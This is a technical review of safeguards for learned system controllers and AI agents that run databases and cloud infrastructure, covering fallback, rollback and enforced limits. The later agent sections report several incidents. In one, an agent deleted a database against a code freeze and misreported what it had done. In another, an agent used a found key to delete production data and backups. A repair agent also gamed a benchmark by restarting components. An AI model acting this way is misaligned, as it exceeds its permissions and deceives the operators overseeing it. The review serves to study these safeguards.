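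Over about five years, ServiceLab flagged 5,560 FrontFaaS changes. Developers confirmed 57% of these warnings, rejected 15%, and gave no clear answer on the rest. If the unanswered warnings were right as often as the others, about 21% of all warnings were false. Production monitoring later found 2,038 harmful changes that ServiceLab had missed. From these figures, Chow and colleagues estimate that it missed 32% of regressions. The true share could be higher, since monitoring can't trace every slowdown to its cause.

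ServiceLab tested only 23% of FrontFaaS changes, which it chose by estimating how much processor time the edited functions use in production. Beller, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Learn to Predict Performance Regressions in Production at Meta*, write that ServiceLab would become a bottleneck if it had to test every code change. They trained a model to screen out changes that were unlikely to cause a regression, which could reduce the number of changes to search by up to 43%.

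The effect of skipping a test depends on whether the system can deploy untested changes. At Meta, a change can go live even if ServiceLab skips it. QO-Advisor and LimeQO keep the baseline unless a change has passed, so a shortage of test machines may cause them to miss improvements but doesn't expose users to untested plans. A learned controller should also keep the baseline until a change has passed, wherever the baseline is acceptable.

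### What a clean test can miss

Rare failures are hard to find. If a hint is disastrous on the one day in 100 when an input file is unusually large, and harmless on the rest, a single flight has a 99% chance of missing the problem. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, which for a one-hour job would keep one test system busy for more than three years.

Engineers cannot test non-recurring work in advance, and it makes up as much as 40% of SCOPE jobs. Yi and colleagues cite studies of Amazon Redshift in which more than half of queries repeated within a day, but a fifth did not repeat within a month. QO-Advisor and LimeQO keep the baseline's plan for one-off work. But a new index or memory setting also affects one-off queries, and replaying old work does not cover them.

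Replaying recorded requests can also miss regressions that affect only new kinds of work. ServiceLab most often missed a regression because it involved a new feature that didn't exist when Meta recorded the requests. In one case, a change to an advertising service raised its capacity use by 0.62%, but only for request types newer than the recording.

Some decisions change the conditions they were tested under. Suppose a learned scheduler gives a job 400 workers instead of 100. On a lightly loaded test cluster, the job finishes sooner. If the scheduler does this for every job in production, the jobs compete for machines and may all finish later. Testing each job separately can't reveal this, so engineers would need to simulate the whole cluster or expand a live rollout in stages.

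Changes to stored data are also difficult to test. By default, ServiceLab discards FrontFaaS's database writes and blocks calls to other services that might have side effects. This protects users' data, but it also means some parts of the program never run during the test. Engineers can redirect the writes to a test database, but they have to build it themselves and keep it realistic. Even a perfect copy helps only if the system behaves the same way in the test as in production. A query plan does, but an AI system may not if it picks up signs that it is being tested.

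A test can also miss harm that nobody measures, as QO-Advisor's slower jobs show. Adding more measures can catch more harm, but it also increases false alarms. In Meta's A/A tests, before the platform applied its minimum thresholds, the median false-alarm rate for a metric was 0.6%, and a tenth of the metrics had rates of 40% or more. If each of the 65 key metrics tracked by Meta's advertising service had an independent 0.6% chance of a false alarm, about a third of harmless changes would trigger at least one. Over 54 days, 18% of the tested code changes to services other than FrontFaaS set off at least one warning, and Meta has no consistent record of how many of those warnings were right. For a learned controller, it makes sense to require a pass on the few measures where a regression could cause an incident, such as running time for a job with a deadline, and to use the others to help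 explain a failure.

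## Fallback during a run and rollback afterwards

Some harmful decisions will pass every gate and test, so a system also needs protection once they reach live work. *Fallback* means switching to the baseline just before or while a task runs, which can limit the damage within that run. *Rollback* means undoing a change after it has done harm, which mostly protects later runs.

### A time limit that bounds the loss

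Suppose a job takes time T under the baseline. The system starts the learned plan, stops it if it is still running at time aT, and then runs the baseline's plan from the beginning. If the learned plan finishes in time, the job takes at most aT. If not, it takes aT + T. In both cases,

total time ≤ (1 + a)T

so the regression ratio r never exceeds 1 + a, however bad the learned plan is. This is the limit on each job's loss that safe policy improvement couldn't provide.

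In the film query, the hash join takes about four seconds and the nested loop two hours. With a = 1, the system stops the nested loop after four seconds and returns the answer after eight, so r is 2 instead of 1,800.

A smaller a tightens the bound but also makes the system stop some good plans. With a = 0.5, the system abandons a learned plan that would have finished in 0.6T, and the job takes 1.5T. With a = 1, it never stops a plan that would have beaten the baseline. A deadline may still force a lower value. If a nightly job takes 60 minutes under the baseline and has to finish within 90, the learned plan can run for at most 30 minutes before the fallback starts, so a = 0.5.

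The bound assumes that the system knows T, but in practice it has only an estimate, so the total can reach T plus a times the estimate. With a = 1, an estimate of 10 minutes for a job that really takes 20 gives a total of at most 30 minutes, though the system may stop some good plans too early. An estimate of 40 minutes for a job that takes 10 is worse, because the total can reach 50 minutes and r can reach 5. Past running times of a recurring job are usually good enough for this purpose, but an optimizer's estimates are not, because they can be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

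A system with no estimate of T can alternate between the plans. It runs the learned plan for one second, then the baseline's plan for one second, then each for two seconds, then four, and so on, starting the plan from the beginning at each turn. For any job with T of at least a second, the baseline's plan finishes in the first round whose limit is at least T, and that limit is less than 2T. The earlier rounds take less than 4T together, the learned plan's last turn takes less than 2T, and the baseline's last turn takes T, so the total stays below 7T, which is a weak guarantee.

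The system must also be able to discard the unfinished work. It can restart a query that only reads data, unless the query has already sent rows to the user. If a job has changed data, the system must first undo those changes, and the time this takes adds to the bound. It can't undo actions such as sending an email, which is a larger problem for AI agents.

Finally, the baseline must have the memory, machines and indexes it needs to take over. This assumption is the easiest to overlook, and it tends to fail when the system is overloaded.

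### How much to trust a prediction

Choosing the time limit is a version of the *ski rental* problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for b units, without knowing how long the season will last. Renting until the rent adds up to b, and then buying, costs at most twice the best choice in hindsight. Running the learned plan is like renting, and switching to the baseline is like buying, with T in place of b, so the limit a = 1 corresponds to renting until the rent equals the purchase price.

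Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar (2018), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, gave the skier a forecast of the season's length and a trust parameter k between 0 and 1, where lower values mean more trust. Applied to query plans, their rule switches to the baseline at time kT if the model predicts the learned plan will be slower than the baseline, and at time T/k if it predicts the learned plan will be faster.

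With T = 10 minutes and k = 0.5, the limits are 5 and 20 minutes:

| Prediction for the learned plan | Its actual time | Total time | Best choice in hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than baseline | 60 min | 5 + 10 = 15 min | 10 min | 1.5 |
| Slower than baseline | Just over 5 min | 5 + 10 = 15 min | About 5 min | About 3 |
| Faster than baseline | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min | 1 |
| Faster than baseline | 60 min | 20 + 10 = 30 min | 10 min | 3 |

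In general, the cost is at most 1 + k times the best possible when the prediction is right and at most 1 + 1/k times when it is wrong. These factors are 1.5 and 3 for k = 0.5, and 1.1 and 11 for k = 0.1. Lowering k therefore tightens the bound for correct predictions but loosens it for wrong ones.

The theory compares the result with the better of the two plans, while a regression is measured against the baseline alone. An engineer who only wants to avoid regressions wouldn't start a plan that the model predicts will be slow. If the model predicts that a plan will be fast, a limit of T would cap r at 2, compared with 3 under the rule above. The longer limit helps when a plan takes slightly longer than predicted. If the model predicts 9 minutes and the plan needs 11, a 10-minute limit leads to a total of 20 minutes, but a 20-minute limit lets the plan finish in 11.

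### Switching while recovery is still possible

A controller that runs continuously, such as one that manages memory, can't restart its task from the beginning, so its fallback has to take over the system in whatever state the controller left it. Lui Sha's *Simplex* architecture, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), was designed for such systems. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and decision logic that chooses between them.

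Engineers work out the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits. The decision logic switches to the simple controller before the system leaves that region. Nobody has to verify the complex controller, because safety depends only on the simple one and the decision logic.

Suppose a server has 100 GB of memory and a learned controller can increase memory use by up to 3 GB a second. The decision logic checks memory use once a second, and the simple controller needs four seconds to stop the growth. After a check that finds nothing wrong, memory use can therefore rise for five seconds, one until the next check and four while the simple controller takes effect. That is up to 15 GB, so the logic has to switch to the simple controller at 85 GB. At 95 GB it is too late to switch, even though the server still works normally.

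Jobs with deadlines have a recoverable region too. The 60-minute job with a 90-minute deadline is recoverable until minute 30. If a monitor checks it only every five minutes, the system should switch at minute 25.

Engineers can calculate the region for an aircraft or a robot from equations of motion. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* that operating systems are harder to model. Any model is also only an approximation, so engineers would still have to monitor the real system. Databases also lack a verified fallback like Simplex's. PostgreSQL's optimizer is well tested, but it can choose a two-hour nested loop on its own.

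### Guardrails for operating systems

Saxena and colleagues propose a looser version of the same idea for the kernel, the core of an operating system, which shares out processor time, memory and other resources. Each of their *guardrails* pairs a property that should hold with an action to take when it doesn't. The properties concern a learned policy's inputs, its outputs or the behavior of the whole system:

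| What the guardrail checks | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The inputs resemble the training data |
| Outputs | The model allocates no more memory than is available; small changes in input don't cause large changes in output |
| Behavior | A cache performs better than it would with random choices; the model saves more time than it uses; no task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

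The available actions are to log the problem, replace the learned policy with a known safe one, retrain the model, or lower the priority of some tasks or kill them. A developer states the property, the action, and whether to check at fixed intervals or whenever a particular function runs. The framework compiles this specification into a monitor inside the kernel.

Replacement suits many operating-system policies because the old policy needs little history and can start making decisions almost immediately. Retraining is slower and happens outside the kernel. It also needs protection against abuse, since a malicious program could trigger it repeatedly.

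These monitors matter because users can't see most of the decisions. *LDOS*, an ACM SIGOPS article from the same research project, contrasts operating systems with chatbots, whose users can often recognize and correct a wrong answer.

A guardrail helps only if the fallback meets the limit that the learned policy broke. One example property sets a 50-millisecond limit on the delay for a *page fault*, which occurs when a program needs memory that isn't ready. But Saxena and colleagues note that today's hand-written kernels sometimes take hundreds of milliseconds. If the old policy is just as slow under the same conditions, switching back to it won't help. Engineers would have to measure the old policy's delays before choosing the limit.

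SOL, a 2022 framework for learned controllers on cloud servers, took a similar approach. Developers write functions that validate a controller's inputs, assess its outputs, measure its performance and respond to problems. According to Saxena and colleagues, these functions take a lot of work to write, and SOL ties each check to one controller. It therefore can't express properties that several controllers affect together, such as fair access to the processor. This gap is serious because two controllers can each pass their own checks and still slow the system down together.

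### REGUARD: searching for the worst case first

Guardrails require engineers to know in advance what might go wrong. REGUARD searches for failures automatically and learns rules to prevent them. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) tested it on three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Sage decides how fast to send data over a network, Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, and Park assigns jobs to servers.

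Sage shows why such a search is useful. It beats older methods on average, but on a fast link with occasional packet loss it slowed so much that it delivered 94% less data than BBR, a hand-written controller. Extra training on difficult conditions closed only part of that gap and made Sage worse under normal conditions.

REGUARD works as follows:

1. A search program, itself trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a *scenario*, meaning a sequence of network conditions. Operators set limits on what counts as realistic, such as a maximum rate of packet loss.
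2. REGUARD runs the controller and several established heuristics through the same scenario in separate environments.
3. It subtracts the controller's score from the best heuristic's score, and the search program looks for scenarios where this gap is large. A dead link doesn't qualify, because every method fails on it.
4. In the worst scenarios, REGUARD compares the controller's decisions with those of the successful heuristic. It labels each state "back off", "push harder" or "abstain".
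5. It turns these labels into short rules. One rule for Park identifies a risk when a small job arrives while a particular slow server has a backlog and a particular fast server is nearly idle.
6. During operation, a matching rule adjusts the controller's action. If no rule matches, the action stands.
7. REGUARD searches again, this time against the protected controller, and relearns the rules from all the evidence.

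The gaps below are averages over the scenarios. Pensieve's are on a logarithmic scale, so they aren't comparable with the percentages.

| Controller | Gap in normal conditions | Gap in REGUARD's scenarios | Share removed by the first rules | Gap after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79.1% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve | 1.09 | 4.84 | 85.0% | 1.24 |

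When the paper reports the three rounds, it gives Park's starting gap as 33.5%, but the improvement is large with either figure. The rules also reduced the gaps in normal conditions by 19–36%, whereas retraining made Sage's normal gap up to 15 times larger. Sage has ten milliseconds for each decision, and it used about 41% of that time without the rules and at most 50% with them.

The rules are also easy to read, so an operator can see what was wrong. In one of Park's bad scenarios, the controller sent 97% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle.

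Hè and colleagues prove that the gap REGUARD finds is no smaller than

true worst gap − ε − δ

where ε measures how far the search falls short of the best possible search, and δ measures how far the heuristics fall short of the best possible controller. But the values of ε and δ are unknown in practice. The result shows that a controller can fail at least this badly and doesn't rule out something worse. Repeating the search against the protected controller is better evidence than a single search, although the same program could miss the same failure twice.

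Sage's score also leaves out fairness between connections, so a rule that makes Sage send faster could slow down other connections without the score reflecting it. Because REGUARD only adjusts the controller's actions, it doesn't guarantee the baseline's performance the way a full fallback can.

### Azure SQL Database: build, compare, revert

Some changes, such as adding an index, allow no fallback during a run because they affect many queries at once. Microsoft's Azure SQL Database has the best-documented system for removing harmful indexes. Das, Grbic and colleagues report in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* that the system recommended indexes for every database in the service and significantly improved hundreds of thousands of them.

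Das, Narasayya and colleagues (2020), in *Database Index Determination and Validation*, a patent application by several members of the same team, explain how such a system can work:

1. **Recommend.** The service selects past queries that account for most of the database's resource use, for example 80%. It then looks for useful indexes in one of two ways. It can collect the optimizer's own notes about indexes that would have helped, or it can run a tuning tool that makes what-if calls.
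2. **Build.** It creates the index during a quiet period, because this involves reading and sorting a lot of data.
3. **Compare.** It takes the queries that ran both before and after the change and whose plans changed because of the index. It compares their processor time or the amount of data they read, which vary less than running time does.
4. **Revert.** If the comparison shows a significant regression, it drops the index.

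The system has two settings for deciding when to revert. The strict setting drops the index if any query that uses a large share of the database's resources regresses, even when other queries benefit. The looser one adds up the effects on all queries and drops the index only if the total gets worse. As Das and colleagues acknowledge, the looser setting can leave some queries much slower if others gain enough. The strict one is safer, but it still wouldn't protect a nightly job that uses few resources but has a deadline.

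Wu and colleagues cite a removal rate of about 11% for this service. That figure doesn't include regressions that the comparison missed, and it doesn't show how much slower the queries became.

Azure's current settings for automatic index creation are cautious. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning overview* lists it as off by default for new Azure SQL Database servers, though on in the related Fabric service. Azure recommends no indexes for tables above 10 GB. But once it starts building an index, it doesn't pause or cancel the build, even if the database suddenly gets busy, so the build can slow users down.

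If administrators accept a recommendation through Azure's web portal, the service still validates the index and can revert it, as *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) explains. If they run the equivalent SQL command themselves, they may not realize that the service will neither validate the index nor revert it.

### How long detection takes

Azure's validation lasts between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often the affected queries run. The patent application suggests *Welch's t-test*, which compares two averages whose data may differ in spread and sample size:

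t = (average after − average before) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after the change, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. As a rough guide, a value above 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose a query averaged 100 milliseconds over 400 runs, with a standard deviation of 20. With the new index it averages 130, with a standard deviation of 60. After nine runs with the index, t = 30 ÷ √(1 + 400) ≈ 1.5, which isn't convincing evidence of a slowdown. By 36 runs, the evidence is convincing, with t = 30 ÷ √(1 + 100) ≈ 3.0. A query that runs every minute reaches 36 runs in just over half an hour, and one that runs hourly takes a day and a half. A nightly query would need more than a month, but it runs only about three times within the 72 hours.

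Larger regressions take fewer runs to detect, but those few runs may do most of the harm:

harm before rollback = slow runs before detection × time lost per run

The hourly query loses about one second in total over its 36 slow runs. A nightly job that slows from one hour to five loses 12 hours in three runs and may miss three deadlines. Rollback, like Oracle's live trials of new plans, therefore suits frequent queries better than rare, important jobs, which need a time limit or a test beforehand.

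### Slower writes and other hidden costs

An index can speed up every query that uses it and still make the database slower, because the database must update the index whenever the data change. If a new index adds 0.05 milliseconds to each of 50 million daily insertions, it adds about 42 minutes of processor time a day. Comparing only the queries that use the index would miss this extra time, and the effect on any single insertion is too small to notice.

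In *Automatic Indexing in Oracle*, Oracle engineers Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues describe a data-changing statement whose processor time rose from about 76 to 155 seconds after the system added indexes. In another workload, the system built 24 indexes but hid them from users' queries because they hadn't proved useful. They still seemed to slow the workload, because the database had to maintain them for a day.

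Oracle now subtracts an estimate of the maintenance cost from the benefit. It measures the processor time per row when it builds the index, then calculates

daily cost = rows changed per day × build time per row × an adjustment factor

For example, if building an index takes 0.001 milliseconds per row, the factor is 5 and 10 million rows change each day, the index adds 50 seconds of work a day. If it shortens a query that runs 1,000 times a day by 20 milliseconds, it saves only 20 seconds a day and isn't worth using. After adding this calculation, Chakkappen and colleagues no longer saw the regressions in data-changing statements.

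The rest of Oracle's method also exposes users to less risk than Azure's. New indexes stay hidden from users' queries until a background test shows they help. Each test run has a time limit based on the query's past average, much like the limit aT, and Oracle treats a query that exceeds it as a regression. If one query regresses and others improve, Oracle keeps the index and makes the regressed query use its old plan. Azure drops the index, so the other queries lose its benefit.

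Removing an index can also do harm that shows up late. Azure's optional clean-up feature can drop indexes that nothing has used for 90 days, but a yearly report might need one of them. Without it, the report would run slowly, and re-creating the index means reading and sorting the table. Das and colleagues add that a query with a hint naming the dropped index would fail.

### Automatic plan correction

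SQL Server applies rollback to individual query plans, usually with no learned controller involved. Since 2017, its *automatic plan correction* has looked for queries that became slower after the optimizer changed their plans. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* explains that, once an administrator enables the feature, the database goes back to the last known good plan if either of two conditions holds. The new plan may have produced more errors, or the estimated gain from switching back may exceed 10 seconds of processor time:

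estimated gain = number of runs × (average time with new plan − average time with old plan)

The number of runs here includes those of both plans. In Microsoft's example, a query's processor time rose from 3 to 46 milliseconds and the estimated gain was 11.59 seconds, which implies about 270 runs. The database then checks whether the old plan is better, and if it isn't, stops forcing that plan and lets the optimizer choose again.

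The original test required 15 runs of each plan and a difference of more than three standard deviations. A query with an average of 100 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 40 could slow to 200 without triggering it, because the threshold would be 220. *Query plan regressions got you down?* (theSQLSith, 2026), a post on Microsoft's SQL Server blog, describes the replacement, which uses Welch's t-test. It needs as few as three runs of the new plan, or more if the result is unclear. It is now the default in SQL Server 2025 and Azure.

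A query that runs four million times a day completes three runs in less than a tenth of a second, while a nightly job needs three nights.

Both tests can also miss a regression in the slowest runs, because the database checks a plan after a certain number of runs have finished, and the fast ones finish first. theSQLSith gives an example in which 15 runs finish within milliseconds while others take minutes or time out. The check relies on the fast runs and detects no problem, although processor use on the server has jumped from 10% to 100%. An optional setting adds another check five minutes after the plan change, when the data include more of the slow runs.

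A time limit on each run doesn't have this blind spot, because it acts on slow runs while they are still in progress. Fallback and rollback work well together because the limit bounds the loss on each run, and every run that exceeds it is early evidence for undoing the change.

### Switching back and forth

A system can get stuck alternating between two controllers. Suppose a learned scheduler lets a queue build up, so a monitor switches to the baseline. The queue clears, the monitor switches back to the learned scheduler, and the queue builds up again. Each cycle repeats the original harm and may add switching overhead.

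Automatic plan correction could get into a similar cycle. SQL Server keeps the forced plan only until it next recompiles the query, for example after updating its statistics. The optimizer may then choose the bad plan again, and the database needs at least three more slow runs to correct it.

One remedy is to use different thresholds for leaving and returning, such as switching to the baseline when the queue reaches 1,000 jobs and returning only when it has stayed below 100 for an hour. Another is to double the waiting time after each failed return. If every failed trial wastes ten minutes, retrying hourly wastes about four hours a day. With waits of one hour, two hours, four hours and so on, a 30-day month has only nine retries, which waste about 90 minutes.

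A period without regressions under the baseline doesn't show that the learned controller has become safe, because the baseline is making the decisions. The system can use shadow evaluation to test the learned controller on copied work before returning control to it.

### When the fallback fails under load

A fallback can fail because of the same load that made it necessary. Suppose a learned controller can normally handle 1,300 requests a second and the baseline can handle 1,000. Traffic rises to 1,200, the learned controller starts to misbehave, and the system switches to the baseline. A backlog then grows by 200 requests a second and reaches 120,000 after ten minutes. If traffic then falls to 900, the baseline needs another 20 minutes to clear it.

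Time limits can themselves cause an overload. Suppose a cluster is running at 80% of capacity with a = 0.5 when a storage fault makes every job exceed its limit. The system stops all the learned plans and restarts the jobs under the baseline. If each abandoned attempt adds half a job's worth of work, demand rises to 0.8 × 1.5 = 120% of capacity. The restarted jobs slow each other down, and new jobs exceed their limits too.

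Engineers can reduce this risk by capping the share of jobs that may restart. In this example, the cluster can cope if no more than half the jobs restart, since 0.8 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. Engineers can also set the limit in processor time, which rises less than running time when jobs wait for a slow disk. When the baseline can't handle the load, the remaining option is to drop or delay less important work. Saxena and colleagues include this among their guardrail actions and recommend it when falling back isn't feasible.

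A successful learned controller can gradually make its own fallback less usable. In Microsoft's test of QO-Advisor, accepted hints cut resource use by 14.3%. If a company's cluster was fully used and it removed machines to match such a saving, switching every job back to the baseline would need about 17% more capacity than the remaining machines had. The old plans may also depend on indexes that an automatic tuner has since dropped. Engineers who rely on a fallback therefore have to keep enough spare capacity for it and regularly run real work on it at peak load.

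## Which safeguards carry over to AI agents that run infrastructure

The learned controllers described so far choose from a list, such as a set of hints or a range of knob values. An *AI agent* is a language-model system that carries out tasks using tools, such as a server's command line. An agent with a command line can do almost anything its account permits. Some companies already give agents access to production systems, but the evidence on safeguards comes mostly from much narrower controllers.

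### The argument from analogy

The case for reusing database safeguards runs as follows:

1. A safeguard limited severe regressions in databases.
2. It worked because certain conditions held there.
3. The same conditions hold for the AI agent.
4. So the safeguard will limit severe regressions by the agent.

Tests support the opening claim for several safeguards. The reasons they worked are less clear, but their failures give some clues. Neural gates caught nothing on unfamiliar databases, so they seem to need similar past cases. LimeQO's tested hints became less reliable as the data changed, so a test needs to resemble later work. The table lists the conditions that matter for each safeguard, inferred from how it works. "Needs" means the safeguard fails without the condition, and "helps" means it works better with it.

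| Safeguard | Limited set of actions | Measurable outcome | Repeated similar cases | Reversible effects | Working baseline | Same behavior when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints or another fixed menu | Needs | – | – | – | Helps | – |
| Regression prediction | Helps | Needs | Needs | – | Needs | – |
| Conservative policy improvement | Needs | Needs | Needs | – | Needs | Needs |
| Shadow evaluation | – | Needs | Needs | – | Needs | Needs |
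| Fallback during a run | – | Needs | Helps | Needs | Needs | – |
| Rollback afterwards | – | Needs | Helps | Needs | Needs | – |

Conservative policy improvement has the most demanding requirements and is the safeguard least likely to carry over. SPIBB, for example, counts how often each action appears in each state, but an agent that writes its own commands may never repeat one.

Two other conditions often don't hold in operations work. Incidents that call for an agent tend to be unusual, because engineers write scripts for the familiar ones. And during an incident the baseline is already broken, so keeping the old configuration prolongs the outage.

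Whether the conditions hold depends more on the action than on the agent, because the same agent can make some changes that a single command reverses and others that are impossible to reverse.

### One database incident, action by action

Suppose an online shop's order database slows at night from 20 milliseconds per query to two seconds. Its 2-terabyte disk is 98% full, with 40 GB free. An agent has to fix the problem.

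The agent starts by reading logs and performance statistics. A read-only account limits what it can do at this step, whatever the model outputs, much as a hint menu does. But a diagnostic query that scans the whole order table still adds load to a struggling database, so each query also needs a time limit.

Next, the agent proposes raising the knob that limits each operation's memory from 4 MB to 2 GB. If 100 operations run at once, they could use 200 GB on a server that has 64 GB. A fixed range, like OnlineTune's expert rules, would block that value but might allow 64 MB, or 6.4 GB in total. If the permitted value is slow, monitoring will show it within minutes and the system can restore the old one. Rollback therefore works well here, except for knobs that take effect only after a restart.

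The database safeguards carry over almost unchanged when an agent adds an index. Azure's and Oracle's automatic comparisons work the same way no matter who proposed the index. But the agent has to go through those services, because Azure doesn't check an index created by a direct SQL command. A 50 GB index would also fill the shop's disk, so the system should check free space before building it.

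Restarting the database clears stuck connections, but it also aborts every transaction in progress and empties the memory cache. These effects can't be undone, though customers can place their orders again. The most useful safeguard is to limit the agent to restarting one copy of the database at a time, only while another copy is healthy, and no more than once an hour. If there is only one copy, a person should decide whether to restart it, since a database with a nearly full disk may not start again.

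Finally, the agent finds 300 GB of old orders and proposes deleting them to free space. Rollback can't restore the deleted records. Measurements are misleading because disk space and response times both improve immediately, while the loss appears only when an auditor asks for the records. A trial on a copy of the database would be misleading for the same reason. The remaining safeguards are to move the records to separate storage that the agent can't erase, or to deny it permission to delete.

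An agent could realistically misread an instruction. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) describe an agent that takes "clean up old records" as authorization for bulk deletion. They want the platform to classify every action as reversible, compensable (a later action can make up for it) or irreversible, and to require extra authorization for irreversible ones. Under that scheme, the knob change is reversible, the restart is at best compensable and the deletion is irreversible.

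### STRATUS: repair, measure, undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built rollback into a team of agents that repair cloud services. One agent detects failures, another diagnoses them, and both can only read. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes those that fail. The system scores its own health as

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

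where the weights w are positive. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite. Each repair then follows a rule that Chen and colleagues call *transactional no-regression*:

1. Record the system's state and severity.
2. Run a sequence of at most 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. Measure severity again. If it is no higher than before, keep the changes. Otherwise, undo all of them.

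Every repair therefore either doesn't raise severity or has no lasting effect. Severity can't end up higher than it was when the agents detected the failure, however many repairs they try.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30, and undoing the changes brings it back to 15. In a successful upgrade, severity goes from 15 to 22 to 11. The guarantee doesn't cover the peak of 22, because the other agents never act on that intermediate state, but users are still affected because the service is off at that point. The rule limits only the final severity, so a service with strict commitments would also need a cap on severity during the repair.

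The guarantee also depends on an exact undo. STRATUS refuses commands that have no undo and replaces some others with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that undoing every change remains difficult, especially for an application's own data and for effects outside the system, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command. The severity score wouldn't catch such a command either. In the shop's incident, deleting the old orders would clear the disk alert and lower the severity, so the rule would keep the deletion.

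Chen and colleagues tested the undo rule on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using the model GPT-4o:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Retries, without undoing failed repairs | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries, with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

The best competing agent solved six problems. Retrying alone added one success, while undoing each failed repair before retrying added six more, apparently because failed repairs left the system harder to fix. Rollback can therefore help an agent complete a repair as well as limit damage. However, the test covered only thirteen problems and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model might succeed more often on its first attempt and so benefit less from rollback.

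On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), while the benchmark's own agent solved about 9%. But in eight ITBench problems, STRATUS exploited a flaw in the test. The artificial faults disappeared when the affected components restarted, so its agents restarted them one by one. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting or a broken disk. In the shop's incident, a restart wouldn't free any disk space.

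STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems, and at least five times on more than 30%. On a live service, each failed attempt would be a change that affects users. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a flawed health score will let a harmful change through, as happens with a gate.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, compares the STRATUS rule to a rollback mechanism. It adds that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

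### Deleted databases and the missing conditions

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to make no changes and to show him every proposed change first. Lemkin said the agent then fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025).

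The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent's account still had permission to delete the database, so the missing condition was a limited set of actions. The deletion was reversible, although the agent had written that it wasn't. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog, records that Replit recovered the data. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's report of what it did or what they can still repair.

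In April 2026, a coding agent running in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) names the company as PocketOS and reports that the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning, used the key to reach the production database, and deleted the backups too. The loss was temporary, according to *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026), which appears to describe the same case.

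This incident shows the need for a condition missing from the table, that the controller must be unable to access the safeguards. Query optimizers didn't need this condition because a model that picks hints has no way to delete a backup. But an agent with a sufficiently powerful key can delete the backups needed for rollback, so backups need separate credentials, stored where the agent can't read them.

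Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported that another database was lost in July 2026 when an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook the production environment for the test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Shadow evaluation protects users only if the test environment cannot change live data. If the same credentials work in both environments, one wrong address is enough for a test to change production.

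The deletions were also fast. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person watching could hardly have stopped it in time. Rollback systems such as Azure's collect evidence over several runs, but here the first run does all the damage, so the protection has to be in place beforehand. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar case involving an agent with access to a production server.

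These reports are useful evidence of how agents fail, but none shows how often agents cause such losses. Journalists write about the agent that deletes a database, not the thousands of sessions in which nothing happens. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but Cyera sells security products, and a count of failures doesn't give a rate without the total number of sessions.

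### Enforcing limits outside the model

Lemkin's freeze failed because only the model's obedience to the instruction protected the database. Steinder and Franke conclude more generally that the platform must enforce "what the agent's prompts can only request". They want platforms to constrain agents the way an operating system makes it impossible for programs to intrude on each other's memory.

One approach is to restrict the agent to a small set of predefined actions. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a planning agent can repair a service only by combining seven types of action. Before a repair runs, a small trusted program checks which services it affects, what kinds of effect it has and whether it conflicts with other repairs. If the check fails, the program reports which rule the plan broke, and the agent may try again, up to three attempts in all. A second agent then reviews the accepted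 plan.

This is similar to steering an optimizer with hints, and safety again doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The weakness is similar too, since a permitted restart at the wrong moment can still cause an outage. The agent also can't fix a problem that requires an action outside the seven it is allowed.

Agents that write code or investigate unfamiliar failures need more freedom, usually including access to a command line. To study how people set limits for such agents, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, collected the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. They found 1,361 rules, such as "never push to main directly" (don't change the project's main version without review). About 83% of the rules concerned something a computer could observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. The rest concerned things like tone or reasoning.

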